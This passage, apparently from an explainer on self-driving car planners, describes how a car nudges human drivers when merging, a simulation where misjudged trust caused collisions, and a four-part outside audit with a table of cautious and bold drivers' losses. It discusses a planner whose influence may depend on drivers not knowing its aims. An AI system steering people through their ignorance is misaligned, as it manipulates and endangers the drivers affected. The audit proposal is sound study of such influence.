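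A mistake about trust could also be dangerous. In one simulation, the car planned as if drivers trusted it fully, but their trust was only 0.6. Its nudge was too small to persuade them to wait, so they drove on. The car's plan relied on them waiting, so it went too, and about 20% of crossings ended in a collision. A real car would presumably brake at the last moment, but openness about the odds did not prevent the error.

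### An audit from outside

Regulators and researchers can't tell from a manufacturer's description whether any of these limits works, but they could measure a car's influence without seeing its code. Volunteers could drive near the car on a test track, or near a simulated car controlled by the same planner. Four measurements would cover most of the problems described so far.

1. **Cost against a baseline.** Each volunteer drives the same scene with the car merging, with the car staying in its lane, and with a human driver merging. The auditor records braking, delay and the smallest gap, instead of relying on the car's own estimate of what the driver minds. The results should state the baseline, because it can decide whether the car seems to have imposed on anyone.
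2. **Cost by level of caution.** The auditor first measures how readily each volunteer gives way to human drivers, then reports the results for cautious and bold volunteers separately.
3. **Change over repeated encounters.** The same volunteers meet the car several dozen times, with some of the encounters days apart. If they seem to mind less by the end, the car may be giving them more room or they may have become resigned. Having them rate a recording of an early encounter again would help to tell which.
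4. **Disclosure.** Half the volunteers learn what the car is trying to achieve and what it will do if they don't give way. If they then stop yielding, its influence depended on their not knowing.

The merge example shows why an average isn't enough. Here the robot knows how cautious each driver is, and there are equal numbers of the two types.

| Planner | Cautious driver's loss | Bold driver's loss | Average |
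|---|---|---|---|
| No weight on the driver's cost | 6 | 0.89 | 3.44 |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 4.41 | 0.60 | 2.50 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 1.28 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| No credit for reactions | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the average loss falls by more than a quarter, but the cautious driver loses 7.4 times as much as the bold one, up from about 6.8 times. With either of the last two planners, the ratio is 3. The robot then takes the same amount of lane from both drivers, and the remaining difference comes from how much the same intrusion bothers each driver.

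To judge whether a difference is real, the auditor should count people rather than encounters, because a group of 20 volunteers may include only four or five very cautious drivers.

The disclosure results need particular care, because publishing that a car always aborts when a driver holds their speed could encourage people to block it. An auditor might therefore give the details only to volunteers and the regulator, which would make the test possible but leave other drivers as uninformed as before.
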